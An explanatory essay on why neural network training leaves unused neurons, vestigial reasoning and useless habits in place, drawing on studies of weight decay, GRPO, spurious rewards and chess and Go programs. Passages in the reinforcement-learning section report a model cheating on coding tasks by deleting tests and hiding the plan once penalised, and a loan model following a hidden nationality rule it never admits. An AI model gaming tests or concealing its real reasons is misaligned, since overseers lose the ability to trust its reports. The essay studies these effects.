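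(sum of aⱼ)² ÷ (sum of aⱼ²)

Four equally strong neurons give 16 ÷ 4 = 4, while two strong neurons and two with no outgoing strength give 4 ÷ 2 = 2.

With a standard training method, the first hidden layer used about 154 of its 256 neurons by this measure, and about 84 were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the slopes so that every neuron received an equally strong signal from the data, the effective number rose to 254. The task did not require idle neurons, since the network still used the same circle method and fitted the training data about equally well, though its accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

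The outcome depended on how strong each neuron's signal from the data was compared with the decay acting on it. The standard method used Adam, a common procedure that divides each weight's slope by a running measure of the slope's recent size. It added the decay term to the slope before this division. When a neuron's signal was weak, the division mainly magnified the decay, and the neuron shrank. A variant called AdamW avoids this problem by applying decay separately, as in the formula at the start of this section.

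The difference also appeared in a language model with 30 million weights. When Sager and colleagues added weight decay to the gradient, 24 per cent of the units in the layers they examined ended up nearly unused, compared with 0.9 per cent under AdamW. When they kept the decay in the gradient but balanced it for each unit, the share fell to 1.3 per cent and the model predicted unseen text better, so some of the nearly unused units could have helped.

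Nearly unused neurons can become useful later. Sager and colleagues took networks that had learned addition and retrained them on subtraction. A network with many nearly unused neurons needed 640 passes, compared with 1,540 for a network that used all its neurons and 1,410 for a new network. In a further set of runs, the first network needed 1,204 passes instead of 652 when its nearly unused neurons were deleted beforehand, although the deletion had not affected its accuracy at addition. The advantage was limited to related tasks. Every network that had learned addition was slower to learn multiplication than a new one.

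### Neurons that lose the race

Many idle neurons never did anything that training could remove. Pinson followed individual neurons in networks with one hidden layer and found that they compete. Each neuron starts with random incoming weights, and training turns these towards a direction useful for the task. The closer a neuron already is to such a direction, the faster its weights grow. Because this growth is exponential, small differences become large. If one neuron grows by 10 per cent per step and another by 8 per cent, the first is more than six times as large after 100 steps.

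Once the fast-growing neurons have solved most of the task, the loss and its slopes are small, so the slower neurons get little signal to grow and stay small. In an experiment on sorting photographs into two classes, the neurons' starting positions largely predicted which of them would end up strong.

In this way, the capacity a network uses comes to fit its task without any rule against waste. The idle neurons were small throughout training, though someone who saw only the finished network might think training had shrunk them. This effect gives no reason to expect training to remove a neuron that grew large and then stopped being useful.

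Noise in training can shrink unused weights in some cases. Each update normally uses a random batch of examples, so the slope of the loss varies from step to step and the weights keep jittering even after the network has learned its task. For example, suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and the loss x²(1 + y²). The loss is zero whenever x is zero, whatever the value of y, so without noise y stops changing once x reaches zero. The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2yx². If jitter keeps the average of x² at 0.01, this slope averages 0.02y, which pulls y towards zero as weight decay with λ = 0.02 would.

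Noise generally pushes weights towards values where small changes do less damage. The weights of a silent neuron have such values, since small changes to them do not affect the output. In simulations with random noise in every update, networks learn the task quickly and then, over a much longer period, lose active neurons without getting worse at the task. Without the noise, they stay as they are. When the noise is added to the correct answers used in training instead of to the updates, each neuron becomes active less often, but the number of active neurons does not fall.

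### An ability that appears and fades

Training can also remove an ability that people would want to keep. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from the input, such as the meaning of a made-up word the user has just defined, without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues studied it in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using a task that a network could solve either by in-context learning or from memory.

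Each input showed eight handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth character for the network to label. Three of the eight were other drawings of the ninth character, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels. To measure in-context learning alone, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with new ones that the network could not have memorized.

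The networks first learned to use the context (in-context learning) and later lost this ability as they came to rely on memory. Their training loss fell throughout. Earlier researchers had stopped training in the same setting after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, and had seen no decline. Deeper networks lost the ability too. Training on more distinct characters slowed the decline, presumably because each character then appeared less often and was harder to memorise.

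Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, again affected the result, but this time it seemed to preserve the ability. In-context learning no longer faded when the penalty was applied. Varma and colleagues suggest that the reason is the same as in grokking. Looking up the answer in the context is a general method that needs no extra weight for each new character, so it would need less weight than memorising once there are enough characters.

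A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), showed that the old ability had not simply disappeared. It studied a two-layer network that was given two labelled characters before the one it had to label. At first, the network found the matching character and copied the label beside it. Later, it had learned which label belonged to the character, and it found and copied that label from the context, even if it was beside the wrong character.

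Training reused half of the old circuit. The second layer did almost the same work under both strategies, finding a label and copying it, while the first layer changed. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. Except at the very beginning of training, the modified networks behaved much like the originals, including those that still used in-context learning.

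The reuse left the network more elaborate than it needed to be, since a network with only one layer can learn the later strategy. In the two-layer network, however, the second layer had come to depend on the first to find the right label. When Singh and colleagues removed that contribution, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. As with the model that restated questions in capital letters, removing the contribution does serious damage, even though a network that never had it can learn the same strategy.

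In-context learning does not always fade. It persisted when the context contained the same drawing that the network had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that one network kept the ability throughout training and another kept part of it after millions of steps. According to the paper, the ability should fade only where memorisation eventually gives better predictions. Memorisation doesn't help with the many names and facts that appear only once in ordinary text, so these results don't imply that large language models will lose the ability with more training.

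### How much engineers can cut away

Engineers can often remove much of a network after training, a practice known as pruning, which suggests that training does not reliably remove unused parts. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, took small networks that recognise handwritten symbols and removed their weakest connections in 5,000 rounds, with further training after each round. They could remove up to 98 per cent of the connections with little loss of accuracy. Performance then collapsed abruptly, in one network when about 1.2 per cent of the connections remained.

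Without the extra training, performance fell quickly. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, removed whole neurons from a network that had already finished training on handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to 95.5 per cent when they removed 35 per cent of the neurons, and to about 88 per cent when they removed half.

These networks are tiny and their tasks are easy, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of a large language model is surplus. Shah and Khan note that engineers can prune language models with billions of weights in a single pass without retraining, but that the models lose some accuracy.

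Retraining after every round lets the remaining connections adjust to perform functions that the removed ones used to perform. The 98 per cent therefore shouldn't be read as the share of the network that was useless, because some of those connections may have been useful before they were removed.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it counts only whether the top answer is right. In their addition network, Nanda and colleagues switched off a connection that carries signals past one of the layers. Accuracy stayed the same, but the loss nearly quadrupled, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091. An engineer would call the connection removable, but it helped lower the loss, which is what training minimises, so gradient descent would tend to keep it.

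Two components may also back each other up, like the calculation and the check in the reasoning that Zhao and colleagues tested. If circuits A and B can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, but removing both ruins the output.

To find out whether parts of a network back each other up, researchers have to remove them together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The joint effect is larger than the sum if the parts are backups and smaller if they merely overlap. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, made this comparison in Geneformer, a transformer trained on data on gene activity in cells. Removing two related features (patterns of activity inside the network) had on average 74 per cent of the effect expected from the separate removals, and removing three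 had 59 per cent.

Geneformer's features overlapped. If removing each of two features alone changed the output by 10 units, removing both would change it by about 15 instead of 20. There was almost no sign of backup, since the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. The measurements covered a few groups of features in one model, and every feature had some effect when removed alone, so we can't infer how common backup is elsewhere. They do show that a network can keep several components that do partly the same work, each of which is useful but less so when the others are present.

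Parts that a trained network can do without may have helped it learn. According to Pinson, a network with more neurons has a better chance that some of them start close to a useful direction, but nobody can be certain in advance which ones will. Pesce and colleagues found that the choice of connections matters as well. They shuffled the connections of a pruned network, keeping the number at each neuron the same, and retrained it from the original starting weights. It learned less well than the full network, but a network with equally few connections chosen entirely at random did not learn at all.

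## How reinforcement learning keeps habits that do not help

Unused weights can survive training because they do not affect the output. Reinforcement learning does act on a verbal habit, since the habit appears in the output, but if the reward depends only on the final answer, an update cannot separate the habit from the work that led to the answer.

### One reward for the whole attempt

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the procedure compares each attempt with its group:

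advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Chen, Li and colleagues note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

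Suppose a model adds the sentence "Numbers reward patience" to half of its attempts, whether or not the answer is right. In one group of four, the two attempts with the sentence happen to be correct and the two without it wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update then makes the sentence more likely, both by encouraging the attempts that contain it and by discouraging the ones that leave it out.

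If half of all attempts succeed, about 2.3 per cent of groups look like this one, and in another 2.3 per cent the two correct attempts lack the sentence and the two wrong ones have it. Over all possible groups, the pushes on the sentence cancel out to an average of zero.

The sentence can still become more or less common by chance, a process called neutral drift. Over 100 updates, random pushes typically add up to about 10 times the size of a single push, while pushes in the same direction would add up to 100 times. Drift is therefore slow, and it can go in different directions in two training runs that start from the same model.

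Chen and colleagues calculated how purely random rewards affect a model with only two options. On average, random updates make the model's choice more predictable if it picks each option between 17.6 and 82.4 per cent of the time, and less predictable outside that range. The effect is weak because it depends on the square of the step size, but it means that random updates alone do not steadily push a common habit towards 100 per cent.

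### How fast training corrects a costly habit

If a habit changes the reward, the pushes no longer cancel out. Let p be the probability that the model shows the habit, Q_with the expected reward when it does, and Q_without the expected reward when it does not. The expected reward overall is:

J = p × Q_with + (1 − p) × Q_without

Raising p changes J at the rate Q_with − Q_without. But training cannot set p directly. The network gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, only the difference z between the logits matters:

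p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives the expected push on z:

slope of J with respect to z = p(1 − p)(Q_with − Q_without)

If the habit makes no difference to the reward, the push is zero, as in the example with four attempts. If the habit lowers the reward, the push is negative, but its strength depends on how common the habit is. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so training corrects the habit about 25 times more slowly when it is nearly certain. At 99 per cent, attempts without the habit are so rare that training seldom has one to compare with the others.

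Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the habit lowers the expected reward by 0.1. The number of updates that training needs to halve a near-certain habit then grows steeply with its starting frequency:

| Habit's starting frequency | p(1 − p) at the start | Updates needed to bring it down to 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.09 | about 1,300 |
| 99 per cent | 0.0099 | about 10,800 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.001 | about 101,000 |

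A developer who stops after 5,000 updates would see the first habit fade and the other two survive, although all three cost the same.

Unlike this two-option model, real models have no single logit that controls a habit. The same weights affect many outputs, so training on one kind of problem can change the habit on another. Adam's rescaling of the slopes can also make up for part of the slowdown, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the pushes. The exact numbers of updates are therefore only illustrative, but the lack of comparisons is a problem for any method that learns from the model's own attempts.

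The two expected rewards can also change during training, because they depend on what the model does after it shows the habit.

### Habits that used to go with success

Suppose a model begins some solutions with "Let me be careful". It usually works slowly after writing the phrase and usually guesses otherwise. Working slowly succeeds more often, so the expected reward is higher with the phrase (Q_with) than without it (Q_without), and training makes both the phrase and slow work more common. Eventually the model works slowly with or without the phrase. The two expected rewards are then equal, so training no longer reinforces the phrase but does nothing to remove it.

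Reinforcement learning does not steadily encourage a sentence that comes after the answer, even if that sentence appears only after correct answers. The sentence can become more common only through drift or through changes to weights that also produce useful behaviour.

Caleb Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that many passages in chains of thought are left over in this way. He thinks that training reinforces whatever went with high reward, whether or not it caused the reward. He had previously assumed that reinforcement learning would make chains of thought as efficient as possible, which is the elimination argument applied to text.

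On his account, a model can learn to solve a task by writing out its reasoning or by working out the answer internally, in a single pass through the network. Early in training, written reasoning may raise the reward. Once the model can do equally well without it, the reward no longer favours either method, and the mix of the two stays roughly the same. Biddulph suggests this could explain a result from Anthropic, whose researchers put the expected answers in a model's prompts. Reinforcement learning made the model slightly more likely to admit using a leaked answer, but the improvement soon stopped.

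Biddulph applies the same idea to an OpenAI experiment on programming tasks, in which a model could cheat by deleting the tests for its code. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model briefly stated this plan and carried it out. When OpenAI also penalised any mention of cheating, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt at the problem, then cheated after a vague remark. Biddulph guesses that the model originally made long, honest attempts and cheated when they failed, and that the penalty stopped it from learning to open with the plan, so it kept writing the long attempt after this no longer served any purpose.

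Biddulph presents this as speculation. When a commenter asked why the model could not learn to open with the vague remark instead, he replied that the model might be biased towards starting with some kind of plan, or that the two training runs might have differed by chance. Checking the chains of thought from earlier in training would help test his account, which predicts a stage when the long attempts sometimes succeeded.

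### The loan experiment

A test of Biddulph's account used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained for *Do models say what they learn?* (2025). The model read loan applications listing each applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. It wrote its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. Training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but the prompt did not mention this rule.

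The model learned the rule within about 150 updates. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed the rule about 99.5 per cent of the time, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9 per cent of its responses, compared with 42.8 per cent before training, but usually only when summarising the application.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would mostly give the same recommendations without reasoning. Arditi tested this by making the response start with the recommendation. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5 to 73.6 per cent under the original prompt, which asked for reasoning, and to 81.3 per cent under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and attributed the drop to the unfamiliar situation.

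The gap between the two prompts supports him somewhat, because the model did better when the prompt no longer required text that was missing. But "most of the time" is generous, since random guessing would match the rule half the time. If the model applied the rule to some applicants and guessed on the rest, it applied the rule to only 47 per cent of applicants under the original prompt and 63 per cent under the other.

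Another explanation for the drop is that the model based its decisions on its written reasoning. Arditi and colleagues had found evidence for this in 1,200 cases where the reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, left the reasoning as it was, and had the model recommend again. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so they depended more on the written reasoning than on the rule.

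The tone of the reasoning depended on the applicant's nationality, so someone who read only the reasoning could guess the recommendation without learning the rule. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, both applicants spent $1,090 more than they earned. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian but described a relatively high risk of default for the American.

One commenter argued that the network derives the decision from the prompt, writes a justification, and then derives the decision again from the justification because this is convenient. On this view, longer training would teach the model to rely on nationality alone, because it is the more dependable clue. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a conclusion, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, so the recommendation unsurprisingly follows it.

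Arditi then let the model continue its reasoning after the change of nationality, and 75 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. When he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only 37 per cent did, so the model often returned to the rule when it had room to write.

The two explanations are compatible. The model can often find the answer from the prompt, but when the prompt and the reasoning conflict, it usually follows the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning lowers performance by 18 to 26 percentage points. A model retrained to answer without reasoning would probably perform about as well as the original, because a rule this simple should be easy to learn without writing out any steps, but nobody trained such a model to check.

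The training set-up also gave the model little reason to stop writing out its reasoning. It rewarded the model partly for putting the reasoning and the recommendation in the right format, and it did not penalise length. Biddulph thinks a length penalty would probably have removed the reasoning.

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether early success predicts what a model will later write. They trained the model on other rules, based on attributes such as gender, education or income. Before training, they measured whether the model was more often correct when its reasoning used the relevant attribute. If it was, training tended to make the model use that attribute in its reasoning more often, and if it was less often correct, training tended to make the model use it less.

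The starting correlation can depend on the rule for approving applicants. If the rule is to approve those who earn more than they spend, a model that discusses income will usually get the right answer. Ordinary reasoning about income leads to the wrong answer if the rule is to approve those who spend more than they earn, and a model then does better when it talks about the applicant's master's degree instead. Training can then reinforce remarks about the degree, even though the degree has nothing to do with the rule.

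The changes were mostly modest. The experiment covered one model and a few rules, and Arditi and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They also used another language model to judge whether the reasoning used an attribute, and it is often unclear whether it did. The pattern fits Biddulph's account but is too weak to establish it.

### Gibberish that declines and returns

Training can also bring back a habit that it had begun to remove. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for programming, says that gibberish typically lowers the reward and so becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Gibberish can increase again later, especially in software engineering tasks, when some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them.

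These tasks make it particularly hard to tell which parts of an attempt mattered. An attempt can involve 128 rounds of commands and responses and run to 131,000 tokens, but it receives only one reward, at the end. Training then reinforces a few lines of gibberish in a successful attempt as strongly as the command that fixed the bug.

However, lucky successes alone do not fully explain a sustained rise in gibberish, because training also discourages the gibberish in failed attempts. The rise may have been drift, gibberish may have stopped doing harm once the model could recover from it, or it may have become useful. *CWM* reports no deletion test that would distinguish these explanations.

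Meta's developers intervened rather than wait for further training to solve the problem. They stopped the increase by discarding every attempt that contained a rare token the model had given a probability below about one in a million.

*CWM* reports that reinforcement learning also failed to remove the model's tendency to make mistakes when editing files. An agent that makes a bad edit and repairs it later can still pass every test and earn the full reward. To reduce such habits, the developers trained an earlier version of the model to imitate successful attempts without tool errors, then repeated reinforcement learning on the resulting model.

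The update rule can also encourage waste that the reward neither favours nor penalises. The original GRPO divides each attempt's effect by its length, so it penalises each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens only a tenth as much as each token in a failed attempt of 1,000. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, this favours longer attempts. Meta's developers removed the division for this reason.

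### What random rewards do to existing habits

Assigning rewards at random shows most clearly what training does without useful feedback. Shao, Li and colleagues did this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of a reward, whatever its answer. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

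Before training, the model already wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Training with random rewards raised this share to as much as 95.6 per cent. Answers with this seemingly pointless code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers without it. When Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training.

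Random rewards cannot favour a habit for being useful. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, although it was right 21 per cent of the time with code and 40 per cent without. Rewarding correct answers made the code less common, but random rewards did not. A reward that reflects accuracy can therefore reduce even a very common habit, if the attempts without it are right much more often.

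Rewarding correct answers at first made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often, as random rewards did. This habit was useful, but it gradually declined as the model became about as good at solving problems in ordinary language.

It is less clear why random rewards had any consistent effect, since their pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. They argue that this favours whatever the model already does often. When they switched clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable, though some runs still improved by chance. They kept this explanation in a February 2026 revision of the paper.

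Chen and colleagues dispute it. When they trained the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often rose when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. They found that clipping does make the model's choices more predictable, but that this can help or hurt, depending on whether the model already favours correct answers.

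The researchers' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They found gains in a stronger version of Llama that other researchers had not seen in the basic Llama models. But doing less damage would not make a model better, so this explanation seems incomplete.

Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the test problems when given the first 60 per cent of each one, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only rewards for correct answers gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On this view, training still amplifies something the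 model could already do, but the gain in accuracy is little evidence of an ability to solve new problems.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If the starting figure is too low because of the prompt or the answer format, training may appear to improve reasoning when it has only taught the model to respond in the expected way. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that the model was very sensitive to prompts, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial accuracy.

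A more recent experiment separates the effect of the starting model from that of the rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after training on some more specialised data. They trained both on the same saved attempts with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. They tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers could not account for all of the gains.

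With attempts written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later version gained 4.5. Most of the later version's average gain came from its best run, which went from 13.5 to 80 per cent. Its other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. This is what one would expect if random updates occasionally happen to strengthen a useful ability.

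When both versions were trained on attempts written by the later one, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The outcome of uninformative training therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do, and also on what the prompt brings out. When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. When they used only random tokens, it never exceeded 23 per cent.

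These studies disagree about the mechanism, but in all of them training changed the model without any information about which answers were right. A habit that becomes common during reinforcement learning may therefore have spread by accident, or because the model already favoured it. In principle, a useless habit could spread in the same way.

### Why the starting habits matter so much

Developers often add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the model's own outputs, of

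log(output's probability now ÷ its probability at the start)

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-option model, the best value of z becomes:

z = starting z + (Q_with − Q_without) ÷ β

For a neutral habit, the second term is zero, so the best frequency is its starting frequency. The penalty that prevents drift therefore also preserves the habit. Even a habit that lowers the reward can survive. If it starts at 99 per cent and lowers the expected reward by 0.1, the best frequency is still 89 per cent with β = 0.04, the value in the loan experiment, and further training would not lower it. This calculation leaves out GRPO's rescaling of the rewards, so it shows how the penalty works, not how common such habits are.

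The KL penalty can also prevent new useless habits. Most starting models are very unlikely to write gibberish, so a model that begins to write it receives a large penalty. Meta trained *CWM* without this penalty, which may have made it easier for gibberish to spread.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, by either reinforcement learning or imitation. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but imitation made the model worse at unrelated tasks, while reinforcement learning barely changed its performance on them.

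They attribute the difference to the source of the training text. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also explains, imitation uses a fixed set of examples, which may be very unlike anything the model would write. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so it mainly changes how often the model does things it already does sometimes.

In a small experiment, a network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any digit that matched it in being odd or even. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, so there were many perfect solutions. Reinforcement learning reached one near the network's starting behaviour, while training it to imitate examples moved it towards whichever answers those examples contained.

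Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out the perfect solution closest to the starting network and trained a network to imitate it. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The old abilities were therefore protected by the solution's closeness to the starting network, not by anything special about rewards.

When several solutions earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends towards the one nearest the starting model, which is not necessarily the most economical and will usually keep the starting model's useless habits. A leaner solution has no advantage unless the model already produces it fairly often. Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities, not useless habits, so the conclusion about habits is an inference from their results, but the mechanism they describe does not depend on whether a behaviour is useful.

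Reinforcement learning also makes only small changes to the weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that imitation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much. The changes from reinforcement learning also followed a simple pattern. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, and so do the changes to them. Cai and colleagues replaced each grid of changes with the closest one in which every row is a multiple of the same row, then scaled it up to the original strength. On average, this simplified change recovered about 99 per cent of the trained model's reasoning performance.

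Such a small, simple change to the weights seems unlikely to change every habit the model acquired in pre-training, but it can still have a large effect on a particular one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code in most of its answers, so training had to change the model only slightly for code to appear in nearly all of them.

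## What changes when inefficiency is penalised

Reinforcement learning does not remove a neutral habit, because the habit does not change the reward. The obvious remedy is to change the objective so that wasteful attempts score lower than efficient ones. Game-playing programs are the simplest test of this, because winning is clearly defined and wasted moves are easy to see.

### Chess programs that win slowly

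Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win in 10 moves and a win in 60 then score the same, so the reward doesn't favour the shorter one. Developers can change this with a discount, which multiplies the reward by a number slightly below one, once for every move. With a discount of 0.99, a win in 10 moves scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a win in 60 scores about 0.55.

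When only the result counts, a program can learn to win inefficiently. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned from games against itself, is an example. Tanseco (2019) complained in *Lc0 Weird Endgame Play When Ahead in Material* that Leela gave up pieces for nothing when it was ahead and eventually won in a style like "that of a drunkard". Users also saw it shuffle pieces back and forth in positions it could have won quickly.

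Users disagreed about whether Leela's habit of giving pieces away was a weakness. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a forum thread started by user 123, one person argued that the habit must lower Leela's rating. Another replied that ratings depend on results, not material, and that Leela gave pieces away when it calculated that this would not change the result. Dietrich Kappe, who had trained endgame networks for Leela, thought the games were "just ugly" but the results were good.

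Another user, Warren Smith, raised the better objection that Leela had given up its queen in a drawn position. This did no harm against a perfect opponent but removed any chance that a weaker one would make a mistake. A habit that is harmless against the opponents a program meets in training can therefore hurt its results against others.

Leela eventually won, presumably because the rules of chess punish endless delay. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a program that shuffles its pieces for too long risks losing half a point. The objective did not penalise wasting 40 moves before winning.

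To address this, the developers added a new output to the network, the "moves left head" (LCZero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). It predicts how many plies (moves by one side) remain in the game (Haque, 2021). To make the prediction affect play, the developers also added a bonus for moves that lead to shorter wins.

The bonus is small. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. According to LCZero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus adds at most 0.03 by default, and it applies only when the rating is above 0.80 or below −0.80. In a losing position, it favours the longer game.

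The limit matters because a discount can encourage gambling. With a discount of 0.99, a certain win in 60 moves is worth 0.55. A gamble that wins in 10 moves with probability 0.61, and otherwise loses, is also worth 0.55, so the program would accept a 39 per cent risk of losing to save 50 moves. With a bonus of at most 0.03, Leela can give up only a very small part of its winning chances for speed. A discount much closer to one would also reduce gambling, but it would discourage delay less.

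It is unclear how much the new output reduced shuffling. The announcement said only that it would "hopefully" do so. In the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* (2020), Karlson Pfannschmidt, who had helped test the feature, suggested settings with a limit of 0.9 and predicted that users would "most likely" see much less shuffling. A year later, a user wrote on Leela's forum that the project lacked the measurements and experiments needed to tell whether the feature had helped. The developers evidently thought the feature worth using, since LCZero lists a limit of 0.1 among Leela's settings for a championship final against the program Stockfish.

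The bonus acts when Leela chooses a move, so it can suppress shuffling without removing the tendency from the network. The developers hoped that using the bonus in Leela's training games would teach the network itself to favour direct wins.

### Slack moves in Go

Go programs had a similar habit. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo often played poor moves late in the game. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) attributes these moves to a reward that is the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 50.

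They model the probability of winning as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

where α is the player's expected lead in points, β measures how firmly that lead settles the game, and x is a number of bonus points. With no bonus and β = 1, a lead of 10 points gives a winning probability of 0.99995. A careless move that wastes 3 points lowers it to 0.9991. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which an error in the program's estimate could easily hide. The slope of the curve contains the same factor p(1 − p) that slows the correction of near-certain habits in reinforcement learning.

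SAI, a Go program that Morandin and colleagues built, can show the effect of wasted points by evaluating moves as if the leader had a handicap. With a 10-point handicap, a player who leads by 10 points has an even chance of winning, and wasting 3 points lowers that chance from 0.50 to 0.05. In their tests on a small 9 × 9 board, SAI played fewer poor moves than Leela Zero, a Go program without this adjustment.

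KataGo, another Go program, includes the score in its objective. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner. Predicting ownership also helps with credit assignment. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of each point can show where the mistake was when the result alone can't. Wu found that these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient.

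When KataGo chooses a move, it combines the chance of winning with a function of the score. Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, a thread on Leela's forum, gives a rough version of the formula:

value = 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, + 0.1 × arctan(final score)

Under this formula, a win by 1 point is worth 1.08, a win by 5 is worth 1.14 and a win by 73 is worth 1.16, so the first few extra points count most. To win by 5 points instead of 1, a program using the formula would risk losing by a point only if the chance of that loss was less than 3 per cent.

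Smith reports that KataGo does not show the usual slack play. This is a user's judgement rather than a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the formula, which lowers the value of any move that gives points away.

Smith suggested that Leela could likewise get extra credit for winning with more material. Another user objected that chess lacks a suitable measure. More territory never hurts a Go player's chances, but a chess player can have more pieces and still lose. A penalty on waste therefore works best when the developer can measure waste without also penalising something that helps the system win.

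### Reasoning that goes on too long

Reasoning models rewarded only for correct answers are in much the same position as Leela in a won endgame. Once a model has found the answer, writing more text usually doesn't lower its reward.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, and both its accuracy and its average response length grew during training. Some of this extra length was surely useful, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found that R1 did best on each mathematics problem within a certain range of lengths, and that longer chains of thought were much less accurate. R1 often returned to framings of the problem that it had already examined. Early tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss also found a best length.

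This pattern alone doesn't show that the extra text does harm, because a model may write more when an attempt is already going wrong. Limiting the length is a better test. When Marjanović and colleagues enforced a token budget, R1's running costs fell considerably and its accuracy hardly changed. But R1 struggled to keep to a budget stated only in the prompt. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes similar findings from other studies. Models trained by reinforcement learning often wrote out their reasoning even when told to go straight to the answer, whereas models trained by imitation followed the instruction.

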